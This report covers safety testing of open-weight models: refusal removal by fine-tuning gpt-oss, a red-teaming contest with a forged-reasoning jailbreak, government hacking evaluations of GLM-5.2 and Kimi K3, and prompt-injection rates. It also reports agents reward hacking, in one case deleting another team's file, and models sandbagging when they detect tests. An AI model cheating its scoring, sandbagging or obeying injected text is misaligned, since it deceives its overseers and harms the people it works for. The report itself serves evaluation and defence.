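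OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's training system, which is probably better than anything such an attacker would have. First they rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be better at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI released neither version and described the training only in outline.

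Wallace and colleagues chose their subjects from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from dangerous at it and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The framework has a level called "High" in each area. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with making known biological threats.

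### What the altered versions could do

For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. The table shows how the altered versions of gpt-oss-120b performed.

| Test | Mark for comparison | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
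|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the mark |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average human score) | Above the mark |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below the mark |
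| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the mark |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | o3's score | 3 percentage points lower |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | o3 solved none unaided | Solved none unaided |

The first row shows why refusal tests are a poor guide to what an open-weight model can do. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but the altered version scored higher than the experts.

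The altered model did well on questions that tested knowledge but poorly on working out why an experiment had failed. This is somewhat reassuring, because a novice in a laboratory needs that kind of help. But most of the questions used harmless stand-ins for the real steps, and nobody measured whether a novice could do more with the model than without it.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests in the researchers' main comparison and lost on the other three. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test too, so the one-point lead means little. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

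The extra hacking training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through ordinary incompetence, such as misjudging time limits, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas. Repeated attempts improved its results only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program could make that many attempts in private, but doing so against a live system would probably set off alarms.

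OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither altered version had reached High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training dataset was fairly small, their model had only basic tools, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The estimate will also become less reliable over time because, although the weights of gpt-oss never change, people will find better ways to fine-tune them and better software to run them.

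### How much the release added

Because OpenAI couldn't intervene after publishing the weights, it put more emphasis on marginal risk than it had for earlier releases. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond existing models and tools. The altered biology model was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, mostly by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on knowledge that is rarely written down and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on published laboratory procedures. On unpublished procedures, even the unaltered gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology, without significantly advancing the frontier.

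The comparison was unequal because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other companies' models for harm. This supports their conclusion, since fine-tuning would probably have raised the other models' scores and reduced gpt-oss's lead.

A more troubling problem is that the marginal risk depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the altered version scored about three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell even though the model hadn't changed. Small increases in risk can also add up over a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

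To assess absolute risk, OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with o3. It argued that o3 was below High and the altered gpt-oss was no better overall, so gpt-oss was below High too. This argument holds only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies hacking by AI agents, to review its method. It gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and an hour to question the researchers. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, because OpenAI hadn't yet run the experiments on gpt-oss that the reviewers' advice would shape.

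OpenAI later said it had asked for a review of its methods rather than independent experiments because few outsiders had the computing power and expertise to repeat the fine-tuning. This is a fair reason not to ask them to train the model, but they could still test a model that OpenAI had trained. SecureBio did so and found the altered gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It made the simulated attack stronger by giving the model more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also built the test with unpublished procedures, which the model couldn't have memorised from the internet, and reported refusals separately from failed attempts. These changes were improvements because a weak attack or a contaminated test would have made the results hard to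 interpret.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. One was to have the model generate several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried similar methods on some evaluations and expected little gain. Another was to measure how much an open model could help someone by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI thought this would show little, since closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions. But a real attacker would ask harmful questions, so the low refusal rate is as much a reason to doubt the test questions as the recommendation.

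The third was to stop using ProtocolQA, the test with published laboratory procedures, when deciding whether a model had reached High. The reviewers objected that it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.

METR (2025) noted in its public statement that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A model's classification might therefore depend on this one test. METR asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". It later said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers therefore can't check how close gpt-oss or o3 came to High, although they can check that gpt-oss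 scored below o3 on most tests.

METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reported that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of them, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may well be the request for clear criteria, one of METR's six urgent recommendations, which METR counted as only partly addressed. METR considered the other five urgent recommendations implemented.

OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if someone with more money than the imagined attacker improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights.

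METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve the statement. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change. But the reference concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the most important disagreement in the review, and it seems unlikely to have revealed anything secret.

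### The $500,000 challenge

OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, on the day it released the weights. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest covered gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model. OpenAI had done its harmful fine-tuning on the larger model, so the contestants weren't checking that experiment.

Entrants had three weeks, and each team could submit up to five flaws, with experiments that others could repeat. The news site Turkmenportal reported that teams could have up to five members and one entry each, and that a jury from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would award ten prizes of $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a research centre that had a member among the top 20, reports more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries. Teams of five would account for at most 3,000 participants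 across 600 entries, so a large share of the 5,900 probably never submitted anything.

OpenAI wanted flaws that nobody had reported before. It was interested in models that cheat for a high score, deceive people, hide their abilities during tests or misuse their tools, and in ways to manipulate the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Winning required more than one shocking reply, which makes the contest a better test than the 50-minute sessions at DEF CON in 2023.

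*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by a participant who writes as ndurner, describes an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. that put forged reasoning into the user's message. The forgery could cite a made-up policy that anyone with a lucky coin may receive restricted information, and the model would follow it. Ye and Jasmine C. also trained a classifier on the model's activations, and it labelled the forged text as the model's own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on the closed o4-mini. Because the classifier needed access to activations, which the open weights provided, the open model helped explain a flaw in a closed one.

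Holistic AI (2025), a company working with University College London, won one of the ten prizes. It compared tests of the model alone with tests of the model acting as an agent, and says this exposed flaws that nobody could have discovered before. That claim comes from the winner's own press release, but the comparison is useful because people who download gpt-oss often connect it to other software.

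ndurner's own entry received an honourable mention. According to ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the jury praised its work on sandbagging by models that can tell they are being tested. ndurner later corrected a different result in the entry, where a mistake in the baseline had made an effect point in the wrong direction, and published the prompts and code for others to check. The jury had about two weeks to judge more than 600 entries with up to five findings each, so it could hardly have repeated most of the experiments. People outside the jury can repeat them, since both the model and the entries are public.

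### What OpenAI could still change

OpenAI could not use these findings to change the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, but it could turn them into tests for its next models. It could also publish additional tools, and it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety models built on gpt-oss. Companies that run gpt-oss could retrain it to resist a particular attack, but someone who wants a dangerous model can ignore all of these measures.

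OpenAI already knew about one of the weaknesses when it released the weights. It had trained gpt-oss to put the instructions of whoever runs the model above those of the user. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss model resisted 64 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini. The lucky-coin attack also got around this ranking of instructions. OpenAI could have run the contest on its own servers for three weeks before the release and used the results to retrain the model. Contestants would not have had access to the activations in that round, but a second round after the release could have provided it.

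In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but criticised its scope. She argued that by asking for new flaws, OpenAI drew attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. It was also unclear which flaws OpenAI considered known, or whether it had fixed them. She thought the paper on worst-case risks had a similar bias, because it considered only biology and cybersecurity.

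Paying prizes for new flaws makes sense, since a developer gains little by buying reports of flaws it already knows about. OpenAI tested some familiar harms separately. In its harder set of simulated conversations, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe answers about sexual content involving minors 87 per cent of the time, and the larger model 97 per cent. But those figures support Weedon's main concern, because the smaller model's 13 per cent failure rate on such a subject is alarming and no contestant would have won $50,000 for reporting it. She also asked OpenAI to report how it chose which findings to act on and what changed as a result. When a contest's entries are public, the list of repairs should be public too, and OpenAI could easily publish one.

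### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to train away, so a more promising safeguard for open-weight models is to keep them from learning dangerous facts.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text in several biology collections. The halving seems to have had little effect, perhaps because a model can still learn the material from half as much text. After the researchers removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, even though o4-mini had learned from the full collections.

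For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch. Each model had the same design and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some models they removed biological-threat material from the text. This was a fairer experiment than comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which differed in many other ways.

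Their filter had two stages. First, a program passed any document that contained fewer than two words from a blocklist, which included terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents passed. A small language model then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main collection.

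O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. A model can do well on it without knowing any biology, because the longest answer is correct 46 per cent of the time. They therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did little better than chance on this second version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

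The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps, but the models still did poorly. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when a forbidden subject comes up. It soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on such articles did not give them the missing knowledge.

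Running ten thousand steps is a small obstacle in itself. The attack used about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But a government or a well-funded group could afford it, and if one person publishes the retrained weights, nobody else has to repeat the work.

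Filtering also does little to stop a model from using dangerous information given to it in a prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself. It would help less if the user could read the same page, though a model can also explain the page or notice what the user has misunderstood.

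Training the models on made-up biology, to replace the missing facts with false ones, gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised their scores on the threat questions. Filtering seems unsuited to problems such as abusive language, perhaps because a model can produce an insult without having learned any particular fact.

The models in this experiment had 6.9 billion weights and were less capable than other open models of that size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and removing that biology too would make the model useless to biologists. Filtering is still the best of these protections for open weights. It adds little to the cost of training, it survives ordinary fine-tuning, and it forces an attacker to find data as well as computing power. It should be one of several precautions, and developers should test it by fine-tuning the filtered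 model, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### Is gpt-oss typical?

Most open-weight models get far less scrutiny than gpt-oss did. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, proposes four approaches to "proportional evaluation", because most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and don't account for the particular risks of open weights. It used these approaches as criteria to review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

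Testers of a closed model can assume that every user goes through the developer's safeguards. That assumption fails when the weights are public, so testing the released version reveals little about the altered models that people may later run. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 had the same shortcoming, since it counted unsafe answers from the model as released but didn't measure what the model could do after retraining.

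RAND's summary doesn't name the family that met all four criteria, though OpenAI's models are an obvious candidate. If gpt-oss was the exception, the other 36 families were tested less thoroughly by RAND's criteria. If it wasn't, even a deliberate attempt to make the model dangerous, combined with outside review, didn't satisfy all four. The figures measure how developers test their models, not how dangerous the models are. A family that met none of the criteria might still be harmless, but outsiders would have less evidence that it was.

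Cost explains only part of this. A small laboratory cannot afford an attack with a million-dollar budget, but removing a model's refusals and running existing biology and hacking tests on the result are both cheap. Any developer that can train a competitive model can afford to do both before releasing it.

Testing the modified versions made after release is much harder, because thousands are already in circulation and new ones keep appearing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that repeating fine-tuning attacks on so many models would take a lot of computing power. The original developer is best placed to run these attacks, because it can run them once, before anyone has copied the model.

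## Government and independent tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

When Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it reported no test results for the model's hacking ability or safeguards. This was common, as most of the open-weight families in RAND's review met none of its criteria for testing. Outsiders had to run those tests themselves, which they could do without asking Z.ai. A month later Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3. American and British government testers published results for it before its weights were due to be released, and they could run fewer tests than were possible on GLM-5.2.

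### What CAISI did with the weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on cloud servers it controlled, and finished its assessment 22 days after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the testers never used Z.ai's API or another company's hosted copy, and warns that those might give different results, especially for safeguards. A hosting company can add a filter, and a tester might mistake the filter's refusals for the model's own. CAISI used a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

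Two of the tests measured hacking. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for up to 16 achievements, which range from crashing the program to running any code on the target. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text. CAISI also used PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

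| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from some of the puzzles) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| School mathematics contest | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

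CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Its apparent gap with closed models depends heavily on the test. It matched the best closed models at school mathematics, but scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its ability roughly between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. PortBench's questions are private, so GLM-5.2 can't have memorised them. This makes the test fairer than a public benchmark, but nobody outside CAISI can repeat it.

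Some early tests by security companies were more favorable. Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These findings may be compatible with CAISI's results, because finding a flaw is a different task from building an attack that exploits it. Irregular, a commercial evaluator that also ran its own copy of the weights, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did best on short, well-defined technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research into real software.

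### Two accounts of GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages, and it never refused to continue.

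The safety nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The two accounts of hacking are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work involved. A request for help sabotaging a hospital gives the model a reason to refuse, whereas someone who supplies a vulnerable program and asks for a working attack could be an employee of the company that makes it. SaferAI's result matches CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, where the model also refused nothing. The biology results are harder to reconcile because CAISI did get some refusals. SaferAI may have asked milder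 questions, or ones that looked more like ordinary laboratory work.

Refusals of this kind offer little protection because an attacker can leave the malicious purpose out of the request. But stricter refusals block security staff who need to build an attack to test a repair.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with no added filter and the closed models with their developers' filters on. This comparison is reasonable because it reflects what a user of each model would encounter. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights, so it could also have tested a copy with its refusals removed or fine-tuned the model for harm as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It did neither, and therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

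GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking through instructions hidden in emails or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in a simulated office. When CAISI had a program search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours restricting Chinese AI, calls Chinese models' safeguards "consistently weak". That is too sweeping for GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, but it fits any model's trained refusals once an attacker has the weights.

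### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the first version of their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They probably tested the model through a hosted service, though they don't say how they accessed it. They explain that the model's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests.

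Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack in the test. The American models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

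The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work out the rest of the attack on its own. Each of Kimi K3's ten attempts could use up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
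|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide to the difference between the models.

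A single success still matters, because an attacker can try repeatedly. UK AISI estimated that a run of this length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 cost twice as much and succeeded one time in ten, an attacker could expect a success for less than $1,000. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. A real company might be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

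Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes didn't name the American models in the comparison. The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier was only 57.2 per cent, so the new comparison must have used stronger models or a different setup. Kimi K3's 32.2 per cent was not far below the scores CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already publicly available. The two reports aren't fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the second. But a model "significantly below" the best closed models can still be fairly close to the ones most people could use.

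Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. The institutes had asked for the American models without their filters to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whose safeguards work better. If the testers used a hosted copy of Kimi K3, any filters on that service also didn't block the attacks.

### How evaluators estimate the lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models are behind by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for a specialist with ten years' experience. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5,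 which was almost seven months older. UK AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these two results.

CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, which puts models on one scale even if some did not take every test. It then compares a Chinese model with earlier American ones and with a line fitted through the leading models' abilities over time.

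On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

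| Model | Evaluator | What the tests covered | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
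| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper about refusals in biology, cites a general estimate of four months from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

The government estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest. CAISI and UK AISI both put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking. CAISI's eight-month estimate was for an older model and gave five subjects equal weight. UK AISI's headline range slightly overstates V4 Pro's ability, because V4 Pro did worse in The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

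The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by months. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its own set of tests before seeing any scores, and two of them used questions that developers couldn't look up. Contamination can raise scores on public questions, and developers prefer to report tests on which their models do well. Estimates based mainly on public benchmarks therefore tend to be too short, which may partly explain Epoch's estimate of four months. Epoch also measures general ability, so its figure isn't an estimate of the lag in hacking.

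Even with an accurate estimate of the lag, defenders would know how much time they have but not how large the danger will be when it runs out. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If open-weight models took four to seven months to catch up, they would reach that level between August and November. UK AISI warned against using its figure to make this prediction, because a lag measured before a jump may not hold after it.

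Price also affects what an attacker can do with a weaker model. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro roughly 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, but the extra attempts help only if the model doesn't get stuck at the same step every time. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

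### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The government tests mostly measured what a model could do for an attacker. A company that wants to run an open-weight model for its own staff also needs to know whether the model will cheat at its work or obey a stranger's instructions. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, which had hosted the 2025 agent contest, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models, most of them tested on only some of the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private.

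One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, but the two highest rates came from closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, which overlaps with the open-weight range. Whether a model cheats seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on whether its weights are public.

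The small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Open-weight models did particularly badly on prompt injection, the hidden instructions used in CAISI's hijacking test. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3.

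These figures matter even though people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, because here the person running the model is the likely victim and so has reason to keep those safeguards and add more. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that a company hosting an open-weight model wants to know "it has reasonable alignment built in". The results for open-weight models should also stay valid longer, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

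Gray Swan has a financial interest in these results. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises safety training for makers of open-weight models. It also sells software that blocks attacks on agents. It could therefore gain customers when open-weight models score poorly, and lose a customer by treating a large developer harshly. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia and still published a very bad result for Nvidia's model, which is some evidence that the policy works. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't check the scores by running the same tests, even on models they can download.

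### What changed after the tests

Both Chinese developers took more precautions with their next models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, which gave selected security partners time to test it and defenders time to prepare. It also published scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, after publishing none for GLM-5.2. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also trained the new model to be better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai says it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two benchmarks.

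Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data and practice tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified this. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, and the effect of the measures is modest, probably because hacking draws on the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep.

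Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a low standard, because closed models set that frontier. A company could meet it and still release by far the best hacking model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The marginal risk of a release depends on what attackers could already use freely, so a promise based on comparing each new model with existing open-weight ones would be more useful.

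Moonshot's safeguards were also easy to bypass. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for harmful help, but a simple bypass made it comply with up to 99.4 per cent of them. They published the paper for FAR.AI five days after Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.

It is unclear how much outside testing contributed to any of these changes. Neither company is known to have credited the government evaluations, and Moonshot may have had another motive, because China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement. There is better evidence that Moonshot responded to Mindgard, which had jailbroken Kimi models and at first received no reply. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings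 with Mindgard, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

Users got their warnings from the testers. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 findings online, although the White House had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing such assessments. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot appears to have publicly notified people who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or to have asked anyone to stop using the models. Someone who installed GLM-5.2 in June would have had to come across CAISI's report to learn that the model would build attacks on request.

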